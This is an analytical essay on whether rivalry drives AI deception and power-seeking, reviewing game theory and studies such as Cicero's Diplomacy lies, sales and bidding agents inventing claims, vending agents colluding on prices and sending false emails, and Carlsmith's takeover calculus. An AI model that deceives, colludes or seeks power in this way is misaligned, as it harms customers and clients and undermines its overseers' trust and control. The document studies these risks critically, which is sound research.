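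Later work has made tit for tat look less impressive. Its success depended partly on which programs people had entered. Axelrod found that a more forgiving version, tit for two tats, would have won the first tournament, but it came 24th in the second. Mistakes are a more serious problem. If two tit-for-tat players sometimes defect by accident, one slip starts alternating retaliation. Over a long enough game they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes and average (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points, the same as two players tossing coins. In the early 1990s Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed that strategies that sometimes forgive a defection, or that repeat a move only after a good result, can do better when mistakes happen.

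William Press and Freeman Dyson found a different kind of weakness in 2012. A player who chooses the right probabilities of cooperating after each outcome can force a fixed relation between the two long-run scores. For example, she can ensure that her average gain above 1 point per round is three times her opponent's. If he then maximizes his own score, he cooperates every time and averages about 1.91, while she averages 3.73. Clever optimization can therefore raise a player's score in a repeated game against an opponent who responds by cooperating. If both players use this strategy, though, both average 1.

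### The security dilemma and how much power states want

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants to attack. Robert Jervis, a political scientist, analysed this in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978). The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. A government may buy tanks to guard its border, but its neighbours see that the tanks could also be used to invade them.

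Jervis thought that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether weapons for attacking look different from weapons for defending. To see why the advantage matters, suppose a state feels safe if its force is at least *k* times its neighbour's. If *k* is 1 or less, two states with equal forces both feel safe and can stop building. If *k* is above 1, two states with forces *x* and *y* need *x* ≥ *ky* and *y* ≥ *kx* to both feel safe. Together these require *x* ≥ *k*²*x*, which is impossible for any force above zero. Each state has the bounded aim of being safe, but they can't both achieve it, and each has a reason to keep building.

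Beliefs about *k* can matter as much as its true value. In 1914 many European generals expected a quick attack to decide the war, which gave them a reason to mobilize first. With trenches and machine guns, the defence soon proved much stronger than they had thought.

Scholars who agree that states want above all to survive disagree about how much power survival requires. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a sensible state wants an appropriate amount, because too much leads others to combine against it, as they did against Napoleon. He later wrote that a country able to retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more weapons. John Mearsheimer replied in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no state can be sure what its rivals will want in ten years, or how much power will be enough then. He argued that the safest position is to be the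 strongest state in the region, so great powers look for chances to gain power at their rivals' expense. To counter the claim that aggression rarely benefits the aggressor, he cited a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, in which the side that started the war won 39.

That count doesn't settle the matter, because a state can win a war and be no safer afterwards. Mearsheimer also expects great powers to hold back when they stand to lose too much. The choice between his view and Waltz's depends on whether a government can know that it has enough power. It can if it has a nuclear force that no attack could destroy, so Waltz's view is more convincing there. Mearsheimer's is stronger where armies can take territory and small advantages add up.

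### Limited aims pursued with great ingenuity

A government with a limited aim doesn't necessarily limit its effort, as with the AI that only had to make sure one car was pink. The Department of Defense wrote in 1965 that the ability to retaliate "must be provided regardless of the costs or the difficulties involved". The cap on the number of Minuteman missiles didn't stop engineers from later fitting several warheads to a single missile. The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* reports that the total explosive power of the American stockpile fell by 75% between 1960 and 1983, and attributes this mainly to military considerations such as better accuracy, which left less use for very large bombs. That accuracy had taken years of work on guidance.

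Limits can make a military task harder. In November 1950 American commanders wanted to destroy the bridges over the Yalu that Chinese troops were using, but their orders allowed them to bomb only the Korean ends and forbade them to fly over China. Suppose one attack plan in four would have brought down a given bridge, so finding one takes 2 bits of selection. If only one in 64 of those plans also kept every aircraft and bomb on the Korean side, the task takes 8 bits. The real figures are unknown, but the pilots had to follow the bends of the river under fire from guns on the Chinese bank that they were not allowed to attack.

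Feiveson and colleagues proposed limiting the effort itself through strict controls on flight tests of ballistic missiles. With few tests, engineers on either side would have struggled to develop more accurate missiles, whatever their governments wanted to do with them.

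## Deception and manipulation by AI in strategic games

The third premise of the argument about opponents is that opposition makes power and deception useful. The claim about deception is easier to test on AI systems than on governments, because researchers can put the same system through the same game many times, read its working notes and compare what it told others with what it knew. If the premise is right, systems that compete or are trained to win should deceive more than other systems.

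### Bluffs, lies and manipulation

Bluffing within the rules means misrepresenting private information in a game where all the players have accepted that anyone may do so. Suppose a poker pot holds $100, and Ann has an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless one otherwise. She can bet $100 or nothing. Bob knows all this but can't see her cards.

- If she bets only with good hands, Bob folds every time she bets. She wins the pot half the time and averages $50.
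- If she bets with every hand, Bob calls every time. She wins $200 half the time and loses $100 half the time, so she again averages $50.
- If she bets with all her good hands and half her bad ones, one bet in three is a bluff. Bob risks $100 to win $200, so he gains nothing on average by calling, and she averages $75.

Ann's plan works even if Bob knows exactly how often she bluffs. Playing against him makes some bluffing worthwhile, but bluffing more than that lowers her winnings.

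Lying to a partner means saying something the speaker believes is false when the partner has reason to rely on it, or making a promise the speaker doesn't intend to keep. Manipulation means steering someone's choice by pressuring them, exploiting their distress or framing things misleadingly, and it can be done without saying anything false. For example, a shop owner who offers stock to a neighbour with empty shelves, at three times the usual price and with an hour to decide, may be telling the truth.

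A false statement is not deception or manipulation if the speaker believes it or never checked it. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they often state false things confidently by mistake. An auditor who counts false statements will count these mistakes along with the lies.

### Earlier cases: poker, Diplomacy and MACHIAVELLI

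Poker programs were bluffing long before language models became common. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built, beat professional players at six-player poker in 2019. It learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself, without being taught to, because bluffing follows from the mathematics of the game.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once, and nothing forces them to keep their agreements. In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored more than twice the average of the human players. Its developers had trained it to write messages that matched the moves it was planning at the time, and described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to.

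*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) disputed that description. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. In another game, Cicero went down for ten minutes and later told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

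Cicero's promise to England was a lie to a partner, but it was also partly a bluff within the rules, because Diplomacy players expect such lies. Cicero plainly invented the girlfriend, but it is hard to see how this could have helped it win. The developers' training method also doesn't prevent messages that match Cicero's plan when it sends them but become false when the plan changes.

In 2023 Pan, Chan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from 134 text adventure games in which the player chooses what a character does next. They labelled the choices for deception, harm and the pursuit of power, and found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically. They could reduce this tension by steering the AI agents towards less harmful choices. The games have no opponent in this report's sense, because the other characters follow a script. Whatever pushed the agents towards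 bad behaviour therefore came from the points and the human-written stories.

### Training to win sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less truthful. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. In each task they told the model to stay faithful to its source.

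El and Zou had a language model write two drafts for each product, candidate or article. Twenty simulated people with short biographies, all played by another language model, chose between the drafts. El and Zou then trained the first model further on the draft that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They compared the trained model's messages with the original model's on 1,024 new items, and used a third model to look for misleading content.

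The table below pairs each gain with the change in false content for the same model, both under the method that used comments. For sales, the last two columns show the share of pitches the checking model labeled deceptive or unfair. For the other two tasks, they show the share of messages with figures that weren't in the source.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | False content before | False content after |
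|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In their abstract, El and Zou pair results from different systems. They report the sales gain from one training method beside the rise in misrepresentation from the other. For elections, they report Llama's gain in votes beside Qwen's rise in disinformation.

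The largest rise was for Qwen on social media, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The count for Qwen's sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13, but checking the same pitches again typically changed it by about two. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales. On social media, the simulated users liked the trained Llama's posts more often than the untrained version's, even though the trained version invented fewer figures, so gaining more likes doesn't always require more falsehood.

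El and Zou also measured populist language in the speeches and encouragement of dangerous behaviour in the posts. With these included, false or harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The results were weaker with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, location and income. Misrepresentation and populism still rose, but invented figures in campaign speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly.

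The gains in persuasion carried over to human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This was close to the result with the simulated audience.

Some of the false content looks more like carelessness than deceit. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. A pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The training rewarded the draft that the audience liked, and the audience saw only the drafts, so the model wasn't penalized for inventing a detail that made a message more vivid.

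Each choice between two drafts is one bit of selection, so the optimization was not extreme. The experiment also wasn't quite a contest, since both drafts came from the same model and neither responded to the other. A company without competitors could use the same procedure to find out which of its pitches sells best. The results are therefore better evidence about optimizing for an evaluator that can't check the facts than about competing against an opponent.

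### Bidding for contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which language models play two bidders competing for a contract and a client who chooses between them. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client has at most $5,000 to spend on a website and needs it in 14 days. One bidder is a junior developer who would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other is a senior developer who could finish in 10 days but would charge at least $6,500. The client sees only what the bidders write. An auditor, played by the same model as the client, is given the truth about both bidders and counts their false claims.

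Six models took part, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. After a session, a bidder learned whether it had won, analysed what it had done and rewrote its strategy. Ying and colleagues call this self-evolution, although each bidder did it only once and its underlying model didn't change.

In the version where the instructions didn't mention deception, the bidders made at least one false claim in 84 to 94% of sessions before revising anything, and in 90 to 98% afterwards. The average number of false claims per session rose from 3.0–3.6 to 3.4–3.9, depending on the model. Their win rates rose much more, in GPT-5's case from 6% to 48%.

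Ying and colleagues' bidders were already lying in nearly every session and became better at winning. This describes the results more accurately than the paper's claim that deception emerged through self-evolution. The design gave the bidders a strong reason to lie. In the website scenario, no honest bid met the client's requirements, and the client was instructed to ask whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet them. The client could not check a promise and never dealt with the same bidder after the work was due.

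Ying and colleagues found that when two bidders could question each other over several rounds, they lied in 80 to 92% of sessions, about as often as when each submitted a single bid without seeing the other's. Being able to question each other therefore seems to have made little difference. But both versions had a rival, and the study didn't test a single bidder who only had to satisfy the client.

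Some of the study's numbers appear inconsistent, which is a reason for caution. With a single bid, each session has only one turn, so the share of sessions that contain a falsehood should equal the share of turns that do, but the study reports 94% and 64% for GPT-5. The general finding that the bidders lied a lot is probably sound, since people who checked 50 sessions agreed closely with the auditor about which turns were deceptive.

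In a smaller experiment with ten scenarios and three models, Ying and colleagues gave some bidders extra advice before they revised their strategies. Bidders told that lying would ruin their reputation lied in a smaller share of their turns, about 40%, and Gemini won every contract. But with this advice, Gemini and Kimi made over five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for bidders who had no advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher figure as the extra rhetoric that honesty requires, though they define that figure as a count of false claims.

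### A year of vending machines

Ordinary commerce can be used to test for deception without designing the scenario to reward lying. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which language models, usually four at a time, run competing vending-machine businesses at the same location for a year. Each business starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and closes after ten days of unpaid fees. The models set prices, buy stock from suppliers, and can send each other money, goods and emails. Their instructions are to run the business profitably, and neither encourage nor discourage deception.

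Li and colleagues collected 2,583 emails between agents from 20 simulated years, involving 13 models. A language model sorted the emails, and a program compared their factual claims with the simulation's records. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat, or an attempt to fix prices or otherwise limit competition. Of the emails, 325 (12.6%) met this definition, with at least one in every simulated year.

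About 65% of these emails contained false factual claims, and about 21% involved collusion. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed to Gemini 3 Pro that all the operators charge $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water. In this kind of collusion, the businesses would be cooperating at their customers' expense, not deceiving a rival.

The 12.6% rate falls to 7.5% under a definition that excludes false claims whose available reasoning showed no intent to mislead, and to 4.4% under one that excludes all false claims. Two other models repeated the whole classification and got rates of 11.5% and 10.4%. In a check of 50 emails, the classifier found only 57% of those a researcher had labeled misaligned, so the true rate may be higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did the original classification, had the highest rate when it ran a business itself, at 38.1%. The lowest rate for any model was 3.5%.

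An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email if the same rival had recently sent it one. The odds were 1.65 times as high, so an agent with a 10% chance of sending such an email would have about a 15.5% chance after receiving one. The pattern resembles tit for tat, although Li and colleagues caution that they observed an association and didn't test its cause.

The odds of misalignment fell by about 10% every 30 days, to roughly a quarter of their starting value after a year. The researchers had expected them to rise towards the end of the year, when agents have less future business to lose, as the last-round argument about the prisoner's dilemma also predicts. The agents may have tested each other early on and then settled into a routine. Some of the worst offenders may also have gone bankrupt, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the decline also appears within individual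 businesses.

More capable models didn't deceive more. Li and colleagues ranked 12 of the models by how much profit they made when running a business alone, and found almost no correlation (−0.07) between that rank and the rate of misaligned emails. Stronger models didn't single out weaker ones either. A sample of 12 models is small enough that a moderate link could have gone unnoticed, but the results show no sign of the strong link that premise 3 might lead us to expect.

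#### Intent and carelessness

To find out whether the agents meant to mislead, Li and colleagues had a model read summaries of their reasoning from just before they sent each email. The model confirmed bad intent in 33 (15.1%) of the 218 misaligned emails that had summaries. The main classifier found such intent behind none of the 131 false factual claims with summaries, while two other models found it behind four of 127 and five of 105.

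These figures are minimums, because a summary can omit part of the reasoning. The summaries also showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something in 69 emails that had seemed innocent from their text.

Many of the false claims look careless. Of the 755 emails with at least one claim that the agent could have checked with its own tools, only 20.5% came immediately after a relevant check. The agent could have checked all 137 false claims about payments in its bank records, and in 73% of these cases it had looked at the records within the past simulated day. The agents had no tool for looking up past deliveries of goods, so the data don't show whether false claims about deliveries came from poor record-keeping or lying.

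Agents carried out 56.9% of the promises to send money or goods that appeared in misaligned emails, but only 31.5% of those in ordinary emails. Li and colleagues take the higher figure as evidence that agents acted on their misaligned emails. An agent that relied on a rival's ordinary promise usually didn't receive what it was promised. The study classifies an email as neutral if a broken promise was its only problem, and it is not clear whether the agent that sent it had meant to keep the promise.

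### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played each other and themselves in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual action, which the rules allowed to differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

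Payne reports that the models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. The rate was 72 to 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At higher levels of conflict, most of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements, so a rival that assumed Claude would go no further than it had announced was often wrong.

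GPT-5.2 misled its opponents in a different way. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and on the last of these it announced a serious escalation but did very little. On the next turn it announced a large nuclear campaign and chose to carry it out, and a random accident built into the simulation turned the campaign into all-out war. Although that announcement was true, Gemini had expected a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it announced.

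Deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of the games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

Payne describes the models as attempting deception spontaneously. But players made an announcement and chose an action separately, and the rules allowed the two to differ, so a mismatch is closer to a bluff in poker than to a lie to a partner. It would be more worrying if models misled each other as often after being told that both sides had agreed to announce their real intentions. The tournament didn't test this, and it had no human players for comparison.

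### Opponents, optimization and unchecked claims

To show that opponents cause deception, a study would have to compare the same system on the same task with and without opponents. Li and colleagues compared 12 models running a vending business alone and against rivals. Competition cut average profit from $3,076 to $1,447, while the number of actions per day stayed about the same. The comparison doesn't cover deception, because the researchers classified only emails between competitors. An agent without rivals can't send those, though it can still write to suppliers.

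Li and colleagues compare their 12.6% with rates from tests of single agents by Schoen and colleagues (2025). In 26 situations designed to tempt a model to break rules in secret, OpenAI's o4-mini did so 8.7% of the time and its o3 did so 13.0% of the time. Li and colleagues call the comparison indicative, since their study counts emails and the other counts secret rule-breaking in a test. The single-agent results do show that language models can deceive at noticeable rates without a rival, just as they sometimes cheat on tests where nobody is competing with them.

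The reciprocity in the vending simulation is the best evidence that other agents affect an agent's behaviour, because the association holds when each business is compared with itself at other times. One agent's bad conduct may lead to another's, but a shared cause, such as a shortage that affects both businesses, could also prompt both to misbehave.

*Moloch's Bargain* gives better evidence that optimization is a cause, because El and Zou measured the same models before and after training. However, they didn't train a control model on randomly picked drafts, which would show how much of the rise in misaligned behavior came from the audience's preferences rather than from further training of any kind. In the bidding simulation, revising a strategy raised the number of false claims only slightly, from a very high starting point. The vending study had no training at all, and its agents did not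 mislead more when their revenue was falling. Low stock was associated with more misaligned emails, but the link was weaker when the other two models classified the emails.

The simulated voters in El and Zou's experiment couldn't look up the candidate, and the client in the bidding simulation couldn't test a promise. Anyone trying to persuade such an evaluator can gain by making false claims, whether or not a rival is trying to persuade it too. This narrower explanation fits the evidence better than the premise does. A rival adds to the pressure to deceive, because an honest offer that would have been good enough may lose to a dishonest one. But an opponent can also reduce deception if it has the knowledge and motive to expose false claims, as a lawyer does when cross-examining a witness.

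A simple experiment could separate these causes by running the bidding scenarios with one or two bidders, and with a client that can or can't check claims. If lying depended mostly on the rival, it would fall sharply whenever there was only one bidder. If it depended mostly on the client's ignorance, it would fall whenever the client could check claims, even with two bidders. Including scenarios that an honest bidder can win would show whether the models lie only when they would otherwise lose.

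### Whether learned deception carries over

A poker program's bluffing can't spread to other activities because the program can only choose poker moves. A language model that learns to write misleading sales pitches can also write medical advice and research reports, so it matters more whether the model starts to mislead people in those too.

Ying and colleagues had AI bidders develop a strategy in one scenario and use it in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every contract in the new scenarios with strategies developed under advice to deceive, while Qwen won 67% with strategies developed under advice to be honest. All the scenarios were bids for a contract under the same rules, with instructions that explicitly allowed deception. The result therefore shows only that deception that works on one client who can't check the bidder's claims also works on other such clients.

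El and Zou tested each trained model only on the task it was trained for. They cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to behave harmfully or deceptively in unrelated conversations. This is direct evidence that bad behaviour can spread between tasks, but the training examples in that study were harmful by design. El and Zou's models learned from whichever of their own drafts an audience liked better, and most of those drafts contained nothing false.

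Payne compares the crisis simulation with an earlier tournament in which models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In that tournament, Google's models were ruthless, OpenAI's were cooperative and Anthropic's were flexible. Payne sees similar styles in the crises, although the models were newer. This suggests a model's style can persist from one game to another. It doesn't show that playing games produced the style, because neither the tournament nor the simulation trained the models.

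None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to train a model to win one of these games and then check whether it misreports results more often than before on tasks without an opponent, such as summarizing laboratory measurements.

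## Whether the pursuit of power needs an opponent

According to the third premise, opposition also makes power useful. In the online discussion where Richard Ngo listed his nine tasks, one commenter made the stronger claim that resources, power and self-preservation are useful only where agents with conflicting aims compete. If that is right, an AI system working on a protein or a proof has no reason to seek power.

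The claim that the pursuit of power needs an opponent is partly right. If all the members of a mathematics department want the same theorem proved and agree on how to prove it, it doesn't matter which of them controls the computers, but somebody still has to have computers. A castaway alone on an island has no rivals, but she still benefits from collecting food and keeping away from the edge of the cliff.

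### A proof that uses up the planet

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describe a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky imagined that a machine given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, might rationally turn the planet and everyone on it into computers.

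Nobody in this story has to oppose the machine, and its goal is bounded, since one proof would fully meet it. But the machine can't tell in advance how much computing the proof will take, so another computer always makes success a little more likely or a little sooner. The AI that wanted to be sure one car was pink had the same reason to keep going.

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that power-seeking would be common among AI systems. He thought that even a chess-playing robot, unless its designers took special precautions, would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Most of this behaviour does not come from having an opponent in the game. Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Omohundro's view of what a capable AI would want, whatever its final goal, is much the same as Bostrom's.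 Bostrom adds that people "might constitute potential threats" to an AI that only calculates digits of π, and that they are certainly physical resources, which they would be even if they did nothing to oppose it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a model in which an agent takes resources from people who never resist. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes a simple version. Each region of a universe holds the same number of bits, and a bit is 1 (unspent), 0 (spent) or X (ruined). The agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and spends a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in one region, the agent cares only about another, and each region has six 1s and four 0s. The agent will ruin four of the people's 1s to fill its favourite region. It will do the same if it cares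 half as much about the people's region as about its favourite, since it then gives up 4 × 0.5 = 2 to gain 4.

Thorstad objects that the agent's designers presumably choose these weights. If they give the people's region the larger weight, the agent will move energy towards the people. The model supports the view that an indifferent agent can do harm without an opponent, but it gives no reason to expect AI systems to be indifferent.

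### Two doors

Turner and colleagues tried to show that most goals favour keeping options open. For example, suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a room where the agent switches off for good. The right door leads to a hall with three more rooms, and the agent can settle in any of them. We don't know what the agent wants, so we give each of the four rooms a random reward drawn independently from the same distribution. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right door is best three times in four. With *n* rooms off the hall, it is best *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is 99% for 99 rooms.

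Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a situation *s* by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward from the best course of action starting there, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward one step later is worth compared with one now. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the room where the agent switches off has a power of 1/2. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards.

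The argument doesn't depend on the rewards being random. Any four different numbers, such as 5, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 orders. The 5 lands on the switched-off room in 6 of them, so the other 18 favour the right door. Turner and colleagues prove a general version, which says roughly that if the options behind one action include a copy of those behind another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

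The model contains no opponent. An action in a given situation always has the same chances of leading to each next situation, however well the agent is doing. Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player. Dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of end states within reach, so for most possible rewards, it is best not to die immediately. The ghosts matter only because they can end the game, and a hole in the floor that killed the player would have the same effect.

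The tendency to keep options open can be harmless. For example, a robot crossing a room tends not to smash a vase straight away, because it could then never have an unbroken one. An agent that cares only about its very next step has no bias towards the larger set of options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking power in their sense takes power from anyone else.

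### Goals that nobody draws at random

The proof covers agents that always choose the best course of action, which real systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends it to a wide range of agents whose choices change when their goals are changed. For example, an agent might accept any room with a reward of at least 3 and pick at random among those that qualify. Across all 24 ways of assigning the four rewards to the rooms, it still switches itself off only a quarter of the time. A mild optimizer can therefore avoid the switched-off room as often as a perfect one, because three of the four rooms leave it switched on.

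*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) objects mainly to this kind of counting. Suppose designers replace the single room behind the left door with ten connected rooms, and in each the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. By the same calculation, the left door is now best 10 times in 13, or 77%. If that prediction is sound, designers have an easy way to steer agents away from harm. If a clever agent would instead notice that the ten rooms are much alike, counting rooms is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

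Thorstad also doubts that rearranging rewards tells us much about an actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favour crime. But this doesn't make him any more likely to have become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Turner and colleagues accept part of this argument, since AI designers usually try to specify good rewards. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained systems will seek power only to the extent that they optimize the reward they were trained on.

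Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are chosen at random, and finds that less follows from this than Bostrom thought. Given any two plans, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. Across all its options, it is modestly biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology.

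Two of these biases can favor different options. Suppose each room off the hall is a gamble with four equally likely outcomes, and the agent's reward for every outcome, like its reward for switching off, is drawn from the same bell curve. Averaging four draws halves the spread, so the gambles are unlikely to have very high expected rewards, and the right door is best about 65% of the time instead of 75%. If the left door led to two predictable rooms and the rooms off the hall were extremely unpredictable, the left door would be best about three times in four. In an online comment on an early draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would win in a decision about seeking power. Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim that power helps with most goals has some truth but may be of limited use for prediction, partly because an agent's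 options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

### Short errands and long searches

An agent that would find power useful may still have no reason to pursue it. Gallow's example is an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its mind or hoarding resources would delay the delivery. Similarly, Gallow would find a billion dollars helpful, but he isn't trying to earn it, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take.

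The cost in time is easy to work out. Suppose a task would take *T* hours with the resources an agent already has. Gathering more would take *g* hours and then make the work go *k* times as fast. The detour saves time only if *g* + *T*/*k* is less than *T*, or

*T* > *g* × *k*/(*k* − 1).

If it takes ten hours to gain the resources to work twice as fast, the detour is worthwhile only for tasks that would otherwise take more than 20 hours. Even if the new resources made the work instantaneous, the task would have to take more than ten hours. In a later essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith makes the same point about a coding task due in ten minutes, which may leave no time to break into other computers. Nobody knows how long it would take to settle the Riemann hypothesis without a detour, and it could be centuries, so almost any detour might be worthwhile.

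A short task helps only if the agent stops when it finishes. If it cares about the milk forever, it may keep guarding the carton, as the other AI guarded its car.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It has no rival, yet within weeks it gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds on them. Thorstad thinks this worry fits a machine with one hard-coded instruction better than a modern language model. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would infect everyone, and it refused, saying that its aim was to prevent suffering. This is weak evidence, because the models in Payne's simulated crises often did something other than what they had announced, and describing a plan in a chat is much easier than carrying one out for weeks under pressure to produce results. Still, the refusal suggests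 that some models can tell when an instruction leaves out something important.

### The argument over Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raised similar doubts in his 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". In his view, people who consider disaster inevitable have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He wrote that working with messy AI systems for more than a decade had made him sceptical of such tidy arguments. He thinks this one wrongly assumes that a model pursues only one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically much more complicated.

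One critic replied online that the value of power is a fact about the world, and that it helps to explain economics, markets, biology and computer security. If current models show little sign of seeking power, the critic argued, that is because they aren't yet very capable. A system that never came to seek power would be too weak to do what people want. Even if somebody built a capable system without this tendency, somebody else could fairly easily build a stronger one that had it.

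Another participant defended Amodei with the example of a programming agent. The agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software, but it would still just write code, because training had shaped it to do what produces good code, not to maximize the probability that the software gets written. The defender admitted that people sometimes do work back from a goal, and couldn't have reached the moon otherwise, but said that experts in most fields act largely on trained habit. The defender also said that this argument wasn't strong enough to justify building a very capable AI.

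The critic's evidence comes largely from contests, and the critic suggested looking for lessons where competition is cut-throat and nothing artificially limits time or resources. Such settings combine opponents with open-ended goals, so they can't show which of the two makes power worth pursuing. The point about somebody building a stronger system is also an argument about rivals, since it matters only if the people who build or use the two systems have conflicting aims.

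Turner had pointed out in the exchange that developers train an agent, which then makes plans, rather than picking at random from all the plans that would work. A commenter agreed, but thought the set of plans that work would still influence which agents come out of training. That would lead to power-seeking only if gathering power helped with the training tasks, which is more plausible for running a company for a year than for fixing a bug.

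### What an opponent adds

When you have an opponent, their power is a loss to you. In Tullock's lottery, each player's chance of winning is their share of the total effort. If Ann and Bob each put in 25 units, Ann can raise her chance from 50% to about 51% either by adding a unit (26/51) or by destroying one of Bob's (25/49). Taking a unit from him raises it to 52% (26/50). A mathematician gains nothing by destroying a colleague's computer unless she is competing to publish first. Gallow notes that if we don't know an AI's goals, we have no reason to assume that its power and humanity's are zero-sum.

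Opponents also interfere on purpose. A backup generator protects a long calculation from most power cuts, but a rival will look for whatever the generator doesn't cover, and may try harder as the calculation nears its end. That is why Waltz and Mearsheimer could disagree about how much power is enough for a state, a dispute that doesn't arise over generators.

Finally, an opponent gives you a reason to conceal your plans, as the farmer did when he drew lots for his crop.

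An opponent can make seeking power a bad bet. Carlsmith compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best plan that doesn't. The choice depends on how much the AI wants the power, how much it dislikes what it must do to get it, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. He illustrates this with an employee who considers stealing $10 million from her company and thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Suppose she values keeping her job at 5, the money at 12, the lying and stealing at −3, and getting caught at −20. Theft is then worth 0.5 × (12 − 3) + 0.5 × (−20) = −5.5, so she stays honest. If nobody could catch her, theft would be worth 9, and she would steal.

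Capable opposition therefore gives an agent more to gain from power but also makes power harder to take. Carlsmith's most worrying case is an AI so far ahead that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. Fear of failure would no longer deter it, and it could probably find a way that didn't violate its scruples, so even a slight benefit from having power could be enough to motivate a takeover. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that wanting some power doesn't commit an AI to destroying humanity. States seek power but may also care a little about the people in other states.

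### When the overseers are the opponents

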